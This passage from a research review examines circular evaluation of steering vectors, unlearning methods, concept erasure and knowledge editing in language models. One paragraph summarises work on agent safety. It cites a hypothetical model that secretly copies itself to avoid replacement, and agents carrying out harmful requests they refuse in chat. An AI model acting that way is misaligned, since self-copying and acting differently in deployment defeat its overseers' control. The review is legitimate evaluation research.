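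The classifier that Banayeeanzade and colleagues used to score essays was right on only 60.8% of held-out human essays, but prompting changed its scores substantially, so it can detect at least a strong change in extraversion. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning's weak results on the essays are due to the test.

Poor settings can also make an intervention look like a failure. Blas and colleagues argue that earlier studies tried too few steering strengths, in units that aren't comparable across layers. When they raised the strength until the text lost fluency, their vectors beat an established personality prompt on open-ended situations in 11 of 14 models. On a scale where 6 means no effect and 10 is the maximum, Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.1 with vectors and 8.7 with the prompt, while Gemma-3-27B scored 7.5 with vectors and 9.0 with the prompt. Combining the two methods beat either alone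 in 13 models.

The new test was still closely related to the material used to build the vectors. GPT-5.1 wrote the situations from inventory items and later scored the answers. The researchers chose the steering layer and strength using the classifier trained on the vectors' source statements, and they apparently made that choice on the same situations as the final test. They did no comparable search for the prompt. Each answer also began with "I would", so the model was still describing its behaviour, though in its own words.

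### A new inventory is still self-report

One way to avoid circularity is to score an intervention with an inventory that was not used to build it. Milano and Marocco (2026) reported such a test in *Beyond Persona Prompting*. They added small trained components, not a steering vector, to a frozen language model so that it takes five trait scores as input and answers as a person with those scores would. They trained these components on 15,775 people's answers to 30 of the IPIP-50 items, then simulated a population of respondents.

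They measured whether the simulated answers grouped into the same five traits as human answers. Factor analysis gives each item a loading, which records how strongly the item goes with a trait. Tucker congruence compares the human loadings λᴴ with the simulated loadings λˢ:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^H \lambda_j^S}{\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^H)^2\,\sum_j (\lambda_j^S)^2}}$$

A congruence of 1 means the same pattern, and psychologists conventionally call 0.85 to 0.94 fair similarity. Congruence was 0.986 on the 30 training items. On the other 20 items, it was 0.850 with a small Qwen model and 0.873 with Llama-3-8B. On the BFI-2, a separately developed 60-item inventory, it was 0.806 and 0.803, respectively. Congruence between two halves of the human sample was 0.984 on the same inventory.

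Most of the loss came from switching to new items, and changing the inventory added little. In one Qwen run, the trained model scored 0.842 on the 20 held-out IPIP items and 0.802 on the BFI-2, compared with 0.284 and 0.228 for a model with no trait information. The gain was 0.558 on the held-out items and 0.574 on the BFI-2, so all of the gain on new items carried over to the new inventory. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the wording of one questionnaire.

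Milano and Marocco acknowledge some circularity in the design. The trait scores came from all 50 IPIP items, only 20 of which were held out from training, and the researchers supplied the human correlations between traits. They therefore also gave the simulated people questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, whose links to the Big Five were not in the training data. The pattern of correlations matched published human results at 0.87 on average, but a simple rule that links every desirable quality to every other would have scored 0.82. In a stricter analysis that separated the traits' contributions, conscientiousness was the best predictor of grit and extraversion the best predictor of leadership in all ten trained models, as in people.

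All of these tests ask the model to rate statements about itself from 1 to 5. The BFI-2 has "is outgoing, sociable" in place of "I feel comfortable around people", so the items and their phrasing differ, but the answer is still a self-rating. A behavioural test of extraversion would give the model a conversation and measure, for instance, how often it raises a new subject. Milano and Marocco note that their model could in principle write free text, but they did not evaluate this ability.

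Even within one answer format, a pattern learned under one wording may not hold under another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one line of a persona prompt at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far this moved the model's preference between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version with further training. For each attribute and type of task, they estimated a multiplier for how much the further training had strengthened or weakened the attribute's effect.

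In six of the seven pairs, these multipliers predicted the effects on 45 new questions better than a single multiplier for everything, although the improvement was statistically robust in only two. Multipliers borrowed from another pair, with one adjustment for overall strength, predicted worse than the single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. After the researchers reworded the prompt, newly learned multipliers predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs they tested. Changing only the prompt's examples, or the country it mentioned, often worsened the old multipliers' predictions less. Zhou and colleagues call such effects "predictable without being portable". They studied prompts and forced choices, so their results bear only indirectly on steering vectors.

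### Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

A questionnaire could still be a useful test if its scores predicted what a model does elsewhere. Song, Choi and colleagues checked this in eight open models, without steering them, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). They gave the models standard questionnaires and also calculated how likely each model was to produce each of several possible replies to real requests for advice or opinion. Earlier research had linked these replies to particular traits and values.

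Two Big Five inventories ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77. Their correlations with the reply probabilities were only 0.26 for the longer inventory and 0.11 for the shorter one. The correlations for single models are very noisy because there are only five traits to rank, and they range from −0.80 to 0.90. But a separate questionnaire covering ten values gave a similar result, with correlations of 0.74 between two versions of the questionnaire and about 0.3 between the questionnaire and the replies.

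The models may answer consistently because they can identify what each item measures. Given an item and the definition of a trait, they matched items from the longer inventory to the right traits with an average F1 of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. For the realistic requests and replies, the figure across traits and values was 0.09. Song and colleagues then rewrote the inventory to make the traits less obvious, for example replacing "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewrite, the traits explained 24% of the variation in the answers, down from 49%, with about 9% expected by chance. A vector could therefore raise an extraversion score by making the model more likely to agree with anything it recognises as extraverted.

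Song and colleagues also tested people, whose questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they found similar to their own thinking. This suggests the replies are at least somewhat related to the traits. But people rated the replies, whereas the researchers scored the models by the probability each assigned to the exact text, which also depends on how common the wording is. Some of the disagreement may come from that difference.

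Their persona experiment largely avoids this difficulty, because it compares each model with itself on the same replies. They told seven models to answer as, for instance, an elderly or a left-wing person. On the questionnaires, the models' values shifted in much the same direction as those of real groups in the European Social Survey, with average cosines of 0.60 and 0.47. In the reply probabilities, the average cosine was −0.03. A researcher who checked the personas only by questionnaire would have concluded that they worked. Neither measure covers text the models wrote freely.

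The gap may be wider for agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that safety questionnaires lack construct validity, which for a human extraversion test would mean that high scorers do not behave in a more extraverted way. They identify four differences between answering and acting:

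- **Inputs.** A question states the relevant facts in a few lines, while an agent has to find them among emails, chats and files.
- **Outputs.** A respondent picks from a few options, while an agent builds its own sequence of actions.
- **Interaction.** A respondent answers once, while an agent acts again after seeing what its last action did.
- **Processing.** The software around an agent adds memory and planning, which change how the model reaches a decision.

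In one example, a model is told that its developers will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position would instead see a cheerful email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, with no question to answer.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question an open empirical one. Much of what they cite shows that tools and planning make models more capable, which does not by itself mean that traits such as honesty or agreeableness change. More direct support comes from experiments in which agents carried out harmful requests that the same models refused in chat. The studies above do not test the question for personality steering, since none gave the steered model tools or a task.

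## Unlearning tested on the questions used to forget

Unlearning is especially prone to circular evaluation because its training objective is a kind of test. A researcher chooses questions or passages that the model should fail on, trains it until it fails, and may then report the failure as forgetting. But someone who wants a fact removed usually wants the model to fail when asked about it in other wordings, formats and languages too.

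### What the training rewards

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of a forget term and a retain term. In a simple version,

$$L(\theta) = -\lambda_F\,\ell_\theta(F) + \lambda_R\,\ell_\theta(R)$$

θ is the model's weights, F is the forget set and R is the retain set. The loss ℓ is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answers, and the researcher chooses each coefficient λ. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the forget set, while the other term keeps it low on the retain set. An answer with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6.

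Without the retain term, this method is gradient ascent, which has no natural stopping point because the loss can rise without limit. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used gradient ascent to remove 100 facts about little-known historical events from a small Llama model. The model forgot all of them but could no longer answer any of the retain questions. Other methods change one or both terms.

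| Method | Effect of training on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Lowers the probability of the original answers, with the retain term above |
| NPO | Lowers it too, but with a loss that cannot grow without limit |
| Rejection tuning | Teaches the model to refuse |
| DPO | Teaches the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer |
| JensUn | Moves each answer towards "No idea", again with a bounded loss |
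| RMU | Changes a layer so that forget-set text sends its activations in a random direction |

None of these objectives specifies what should change in the model to make it fail. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the logit of the right one is higher by 3, which gives it a probability of 95%. Of those 3 points, 2 come from the fact itself and 1 comes from the wording of the question. Training could lower the probability to 5% by subtracting 6 points from either part, and the forget loss would be the same. On a new wording that also adds 1 point, the probability would be 5% if training had changed the fact's contribution, but still 95% if it had changed only the old wording's contribution. The retain term doesn't determine which change occurs, because it concerns other facts.

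### One fact in four forms

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the year of Stephen King's birth as an example. A researcher could test a model's knowledge of that fact in at least four forms.

| Form | Example | Correct output | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | What is Stephen King's year of birth? | 1947 | Wording |
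| Cloze | Stephen King was born in the year ___. | 1947 | Wording and sentence type |
| Multiple choice | When was Stephen King born? (A) 1947 (B) 1952 | A | The answer token |

If training taught the model to refuse questions about King, the cloze sentence may not trigger the refusal. If training instead made "1947" unlikely in any text about King, the model will fail on the cloze sentence too, but it could still choose A because no training example made the letter A less likely.

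Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to measure both effects. It targets 200 well-known people and tests models with simple questions, cloze sentences, multiple choice, and questions they must answer one character at a time. The team ran rejection tuning and DPO on question-and-answer pairs, and gradient ascent and NPO on running text about each person. The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama 3 8B.

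| Method | Trained on | Simple question | Cloze | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | Questions | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | Questions | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | Running text | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | Running text | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

The methods trained on questions lost over 40% of their effect when the test changed to cloze sentences. Those trained on running text did slightly better on cloze sentences than on simple questions, but lost most of their effect when the answer was a multiple-choice letter. The multiple-choice and cloze items test the same facts, so differences between the facts cannot explain these losses.

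Guessing explains some of it. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gives the right letter a probability of about 25%, so the score cannot fall as far as it can on cloze. Even allowing for this 25% floor, gradient ascent removed only about 31% of what it could have, and rejection tuning about 9%.

ORT also applies the same four formats to people the model should remember (the retain set). Rejection tuning cut the probability of correct answers to simple questions about them by 48%, compared with 58% for the forget set. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general tendency to refuse questions. In Mistral 7B, NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% on the forget set and 72% on the retain set, which looks more like damage to the model's ability to spell than forgetting.

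Ye and colleagues propose a weight edit that makes the model treat one person's name as another's. It did better in most formats but had the same weakness. In Llama 3, the fall was 71% on simple questions but 25% on multiple choice. All of these figures are changes in probability, so we can't tell from them how often the model would have given the right answer.

### Counting a fact as forgotten only when every version fails

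If a model fails on one wording and succeeds on another, averaging the two hides the success. Singh and colleagues therefore count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j c_{ij}$$

Here c is 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise. The versions are paraphrases written by three language models. Each one appears both alone and after three retain questions with their answers, which encourage the model to answer rather than refuse.

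They also replaced the usual scoring rule, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. By that rule, "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 against a reference that names Paris, while a correct answer in an unusual word order scores 0.17. They instead had a language model judge whether each answer was right, and six people who checked its verdicts on 360 answers mostly agreed with it.

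Singh and colleagues applied the new test to RWKU, an existing benchmark that uses paragraphs about famous people for training and questions about them for testing. The next table gives accuracy on the forget set for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, after it unlearned ten people. The same judge scored both tests. The last two columns show the share of the original model's accuracy that each method removed.

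| Method | One version | Worst case | Removed, one version | Removed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 78.6 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 22.1 | 100% | 72% |
| NPO | 24.4 | 50.4 | 60% | 36% |
| DPO | 28.2 | 42.0 | 54% | 47% |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 40.5 | 68.7 | 34% | 13% |

The worst-case test also finds more knowledge in the original model, so the rise in a method's score overstates how much the old test missed. The last two columns adjust for this, and the estimates of forgetting still fall by 7 to 28 percentage points. NPO beats DPO on single questions but loses to it in the worst case.

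A worst-case score also has a weakness, because every extra version gives the model another chance to guess. A model with a 1% chance of guessing right on each of 20 independent tries has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. With yes/no questions, it would almost always succeed at least once. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote their own test questions about specific names, dates and places, which are hard to guess.

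On those questions, adding cloze versions to the paraphrases recovered at most one more fact in 100 for any method. This result can be reconciled with ORT's because the cloze versions require the same answer words as the original questions, and the model had already been tested on 15 paraphrases. Singh and colleagues did not test multiple choice, the format in which ORT found the weakest transfer.

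### Forgetting too little and too much at once

Unlearning can fail through under-forgetting, where the target fact comes back when the question changes, or over-forgetting, where the model loses knowledge it should have kept. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a dataset called SUITE to measure both.

SUITE has four topics with 25 target facts each. One fact about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question names the Challenger and asks for the number of seconds. A reverse question gives the number and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question, used only in the test, identifies the disaster by its date instead of its name. Each question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions, and different language models wrote the training and test versions.

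The retain questions range from other facts about the same shuttle, which are closest to the target, through related disasters and missions to general knowledge. Some have the same sentence pattern as a forget question but ask about a sprinter's finishing time. Others use the word "Challenger" in another sense, as in Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench.

To compare SUITE with earlier practice, Peleg and colleagues made a narrower dataset for the Challenger topic, based on a design by Singh and colleagues. It has only direct forget questions and questions about related topics, and its retention test reuses the retain questions from training. (Singh and colleagues have since added separate retain questions.) Peleg and colleagues trained six methods on the narrow data and scored each model on both the narrow test and SUITE's. The figures are percentages of correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter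 Llama model. PDU treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with constraints, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' improved version of JensUn.

| Method | Narrow test: target facts left | Narrow test: retained | SUITE: target facts left | SUITE: related topics, new questions | SUITE: other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 28 | 100 | 36 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 45 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
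| NPO | 16 | 77 | 96 | 21 | 16 |
| PDU | 12 | 46 | 92 | 24 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 26 | 100 | 38 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 27 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 24 | 4 | 32 | 0 |

NPO is the clearest case of circularity. On the narrow test, it seemed to remove most of the target facts while raising accuracy on the retain questions from 28% to 77%. Accuracy rose because the retain term had taught the model those answers. On new questions about related topics, accuracy fell from 36% to 21%, and 96% of the target facts were still available in some form. Gradient difference and PDU also train on the retain answers and show the same false improvement. RMU and the two versions of JensUn instead train the model to preserve its original behaviour on retain text, and their scores on the narrow test did not rise.

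With every method, the model also lost most or all of what it knew about the shuttle apart from the disaster. The narrow data contained no examples of such facts, so nothing in training indicated that the model should keep them.

Reverse questions account for much of the under-forgetting, and they may be somewhat too easy. A model can name the shuttle that broke apart after liftoff without knowing that it took 73 seconds. The original model answered all 25 reverse questions correctly but knew only 23 of the facts when asked directly. Indirect questions are better evidence because they ask for the target fact itself. Adding indirect questions to the direct ones raised the measured share of facts remaining after unlearning from 16% to 28% for NPO, from 12% to 24% for PDU and from 4% to 80% for RMU. With only 25 facts, each one is worth 4 points, so small differences between methods mean little.

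RMU produced this result because it disturbs the model's activations on text that resembles the forget set, and in this case it seems to have learned to recognise that text by a single word. Peleg and colleagues found that every capitalised "Challenger" set off the disturbance, whatever the topic, while lower-case "challenger" did not. Questions that left out the name did not set it off either.

They then trained the same methods on SUITE's own training questions.

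| Method | Target facts left in any form: narrow data | SUITE data | Left in direct or indirect form: narrow data | SUITE data | Average retention: narrow data | SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 28 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 24 | 20 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 80 | 68 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
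| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

The better data improved forgetting for every method except RMU, which still left every fact available in some form. Retention improved for every method except NPO, where it dropped one point, and for several methods it came close to the original model's 51.1%. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of method.

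Some of the gain comes from a closer match between training and test. SUITE's training data include reverse questions, so they are no longer a new form at test time. The middle columns better show how far forgetting generalises, and the improvement there is smaller, at 16 points for NPO and 4 for PDU.

The researchers also tuned each method on the Challenger topic, so these scores benefit from selection. When they used the same settings to unlearn all four topics one after another, gradient difference left 38% of the facts on average, NPO 29%, JensUn 14% and JensUn++ 3%. The other topics may be harder, and unlearning in sequence may add problems, but the 4% for gradient difference on the tuned topic was clearly a poor predictor of its result across all four. After gradient difference, the model also answered 84% of the forget questions in that experiment with gibberish, which the forget score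 counts as success.

### Wordings and languages that keep access

Translation changes almost every word of a question while keeping its meaning. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested forgetting across 174 combinations of language and script. They taught small models facts about invented authors in one language, made the models unlearn some of those facts in the same language, and then tested the models in the other languages.

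Because the authors are invented, the researchers could train a reference model on everything except the facts to forget. They measure the access that remains as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

where the three probabilities of the correct answer come from the unlearned model (U), the reference model (O) and the model before unlearning (FT). An R of 0 means that the unlearned model does no better than one that never saw the facts, and an R of 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing. This also deals with lucky guesses, since the reference model makes them too. The table gives the share of access removed, 1 − R, along with the average access left in each model's most resistant language. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

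| Method | Removed in training language | Removed, question translated | Removed, question and answer translated | Left in most resistant language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

Forgetting carried over well when only the question changed language, but less well for SimNPO and RMU when the answer changed too. This agrees with ORT, where new answer tokens were the hardest test for methods trained on running text. The 110.5% for gradient difference suggests wider damage rather than extra success, because the model assigned the right answers an even lower probability than a model that had never learned them.

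The languages most resistant to unlearning varied by method. Russian was the most resistant for 27 of the 70 models treated with RMU, followed by English with 10. With SimNPO, no language was the most resistant for more than five models, and the most resistant languages included Kannada, Kamba and North Levantine Arabic. Many of the resistant languages have little training text, but Russian and Chinese recurred across methods, so testing only languages with little training text would miss some gaps in the unlearning.

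Unlearning can fail to carry over when the same question is written in a different script. In one example, a model unlearned a fact through Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in the usual Hindi script.

Skow and colleagues also ranked types of English paraphrase by how likely the correct answer remained after SimNPO. Questions rebuilt around a modal verb such as "can" or "could" came first in all three model families, followed by questions that moved information into a subordinate clause and those turned into a request or statement. The ranking does not necessarily show where unlearning is weakest, because the modal questions were easier for the models from the start. In head-to-head comparisons with other types, they had the higher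 answer probability 78% of the time before unlearning and 68% after it. The rates for the other two types rose by about 4 points each, which is better evidence that unlearning is weaker on them, though the difference is small.

Unlearning in more languages made models reveal the facts less often, but it also made them produce more gibberish. In models that had learned the facts in six languages, 55% of answers still fully revealed the fact after unlearning in English alone, compared with 20% after unlearning in the best three languages and 14% after unlearning in all six. The share of gibberish answers rose from 3% with English alone to 17% with all six.

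Skow and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose three languages that would cover the other three. Their method, COVER, compares how the model represents translations of harmless sentences and favours sets in which each omitted language has a close match. It learns how to weigh these similarities from earlier unlearning runs, but needs no examples of the new facts in the omitted languages. They tested it on new sets of facts, so the evaluation is well separated from the data used to develop the method.

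COVER reduced the remaining access in the omitted languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average choice of three languages, but still left 27% to 45% of the original access. On real news articles with human translations, the reduction was 6.1% for one model and 2.6% for another when the test began at the start of an article, and at most 2% when it began in the middle.

### Training on paraphrases

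Researchers could answer much of this criticism by training on paraphrases, and many already do. Singh and colleagues compared equal amounts of training, either ten passes through the original questions plus five paraphrases of each, or 60 passes through the original questions alone. On the worst-case test, using paraphrases lowered the share of facts remaining after RMU from 19% to 12%, but raised it from 3% to 6% for NPO and from 29% to 32% for SimNPO. The clearest benefit was to NPO's retention, which rose from 14% to 45%. With enough training, the original wording alone could produce forgetting that held up against new paraphrases.

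Paraphrases may matter more when a model first learns a fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people. Some models saw one description of each fact, and others saw several. They then tested unlearning both on the sentences the models had learned from and on new wordings. Facts learned from several descriptions were easier to remove on both tests. Facts learned in the same passage as facts the model should keep were harder to remove. Benchmarks that teach each invented fact in one wording may therefore misjudge how hard it is to remove real facts, which usually appear in many wordings and alongside other information.

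Even if training on paraphrases worked perfectly, a test on more paraphrases would show only that forgetting extends to the kinds of wording used in training. On SUITE, after training that included paraphrases, RMU left 8% of the facts available through new paraphrases and cloze versions of the direct questions, but 68% when the test also included indirect questions. A test of generalisation therefore has to vary something that training did not, such as the reasoning a question requires, its direction, its language or the form of its answer. Once researchers add one of these variations to the training data, as SUITE does with reverse questions, it no longer tests generalisation.

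Unlearning can still hold up under a wider test. Peleg and colleagues also tried questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other indirect approaches that they had not used in training or tuning. In the four-topic experiment, these raised the measured share of remaining facts by no more than 2 percentage points for any method.

### Suppressed or deleted

A right answer in any form is strong evidence that the model still has the fact, unless it guessed the answer or inferred it from other facts. But a model could fail every question in every language and still hold the fact in its weights, with only its expression suppressed. Better questions can show that the unlearning didn't generalise, but finding out whether the fact is still stored may require changing the model again.

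Singh and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning models after unlearning. One test used 200 questions on subjects such as geography and sport, unrelated to the forgotten events. The model could not have relearned the facts from these questions, so any facts that returned must have survived in the weights. Another test used the retain set, which covers related events. The table gives worst-case accuracy on the forgotten facts, which was 76% before unlearning.

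| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, twice as many steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Gradient difference passed a demanding test of paraphrases, but about two thirds of the original knowledge came back after training on unrelated questions, so the method had deleted very little. With RMU, few facts came back after unrelated fine-tuning, but in the SUITE experiments RMU failed on questions that left out the topic's name. The two studies used different data and settings, so the comparison is loose, but a method can evidently do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

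Which failure matters more depends on who can change the model. If a company keeps the model's weights to itself and never retrains it, suppression that holds for every form of the question may be enough. If people can download the model and fine-tune it, suppression may not last even if nobody tries to undo it.

A model that passes one fine-tuning test may fail the next, as with tests that use new questions. After the standard amount of training, JensUn appeared to have deleted nearly all the facts when the fine-tuning data were unrelated, but 23% of them came back when the data covered related events. Doubling the number of unlearning steps cut that to 3%. Singh and colleagues then made recovery easier by fine-tuning on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics. Of the 60 facts in the other three topics, the model recovered 3 after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000.

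## Weight and representation edits tested by the criterion they were fitted to

In concept erasure and knowledge editing, researchers choose a mathematical criterion and compute a change to the model that satisfies it. If they then test the model by the same criterion, it will usually pass, whatever other effects the change had. For the simplest form of concept erasure, a one-line proof guarantees that it will pass.

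### A classifier that has to fail

Suppose a linear classifier predicts the gender associated with a word from the sign of w·x, where x is the word's representation and w is the classifier's direction. To erase gender, a researcher subtracts the part of x that lies along w:

$$Px = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w\cdot Px = w\cdot x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,(w\cdot w) = 0$$

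The classifier now scores every input 0, so it does no better than guessing. Testing it on new words wouldn't help, because the proof covers them too.

A two-dimensional example shows how much gender information can remain after projection. Two male words are at (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two female words are at (−2, −1) and (−3, −2). A classifier that reads the first coordinate labels all four correctly. Projection sets that coordinate to 0 for every word, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart. But the second coordinates are still 1, 2, −1 and −2, so a new classifier can label all four words correctly by reading the second coordinate.

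The new classifier may need to be nonlinear. If the second coordinates were 3 and −3 for the male words and 1 and −1 for the female ones, both groups would average 0 after the projection. The rule "male if more than 2 away from zero" would still separate them perfectly.

### Other classifiers recover the concept

Early work on erasure used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A 2016 method measured a word's gender bias by its projection on the difference between "he" and "she", and removed the bias by setting the projection on a closely related direction to zero. Gonen and Goldberg tested that method and a later one based on the same definition of bias in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the words that were originally most biased and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original bias of 88.9% of the words after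 the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with over 98% when neither was applied. Taking 50% as chance, the classifier kept about 81% and 96% of its advantage over guessing.

Words with the same stereotype also stayed close together. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg argue that the he–she direction is a good indicator of bias but doesn't determine it.

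*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removed many directions instead of one. The method trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so a researcher who had tried only that one would have concluded that the information was gone.

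Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the method on a practical task, predicting people's professions from short biographies. With representations from the language model BERT, the average gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Roughly halving the gap is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than the near-chance result on word embeddings might suggest. The researchers state that their method protects only against linear classifiers.

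### What erasure can guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) later made the linear guarantee exact, with a formula for the smallest change that leaves no covariance between a representation and a concept. After that change, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess when scored by a convex loss, the kind researchers normally use to train such predictors. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. In the last two-dimensional example, a cut-off at 2 would still label three of the four words correctly. The covariance is also exactly zero only on the data used to fit the formula.

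A concept can be linearly undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable within parts of it. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of each. Men and women both average 0, so a linear eraser has nothing to remove, but among nurses the coordinate reveals gender perfectly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found in experiments that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within each class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes the usual guarantee from one that holds within each class of the task.

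A classifier trained on representations after a concept has been erased may still recover that concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) analyses this case and advises extreme care, even when the later classifier is nearly as simple as the one used for erasure. Deleting a probe's direction can also remove information that the researcher meant to keep, because the probe may rely on features other than the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found such reliance even in a set-up designed to favour learning the concept alone.

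*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called protection against nonlinear classifiers largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) has since reported robustness to such classifiers and measured how much useful information is lost as erasure becomes more thorough. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee for representations that are statistically independent of the concept. In practice, researchers have to estimate independence from data, so they still need to test with a kind of classifier not used in the erasure.

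### How knowledge editing is scored

Many knowledge editors use a criterion much like the one in the projection proof. They choose a weight matrix W in one layer and look for a change Δ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j\rVert^2$$

Here kᵢ is the layer's input at the last token of the subject's name in edit prompt i. The editor first uses optimisation to find mᵢ, an output that would make the model give the new answer. The inputs kⱼ come from unrelated text, and λ controls how strongly the editor preserves the layer's outputs for them. If the first sum reaches zero, the layer produces mᵢ for edit prompt i, so the model gives the new answer to that prompt by construction.

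Researchers usually score an edit on efficacy (or reliability), generalisation and specificity (or locality). If the edit prompt is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the new answer is Horacio Coppola, the efficacy test repeats that prompt. The generalisation test rewords it, for instance as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and the specificity test uses an unrelated question, such as when London's clock tower was built.

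### Teacher forcing and supplied answer length

The usual scoring rule also helps the model in a less obvious way. It uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the correct answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and each word is one token. The model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to predict "Röntgen".

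| Words supplied by the test | Model's next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wilhelm | Wilhelm |
| Wilhelm | Wien | Conrad |
| Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen |

Writing freely, this model would name Wilhelm Wien, a different physicist. Under teacher forcing, it gets two of the three words right and scores 0.67, because its wrong word is replaced with the correct one before it predicts the surname. The test also covers only the three words of the correct answer, so any nonsense after them would not affect the score.

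Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this matters. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and used six editors to correct a model's wrong answers. ROME and MEMIT compute weight changes as described above, MEND trains a second network to predict them, and FT-M fine-tunes a small part of the model. GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory. In the realistic test, the model received task instructions and wrote until it stopped by itself, and another language model judged the answer. These are the efficacy scores for Llama-2-7b-chat, with each edit made separately on a fresh copy of the model.

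| Editor | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 |

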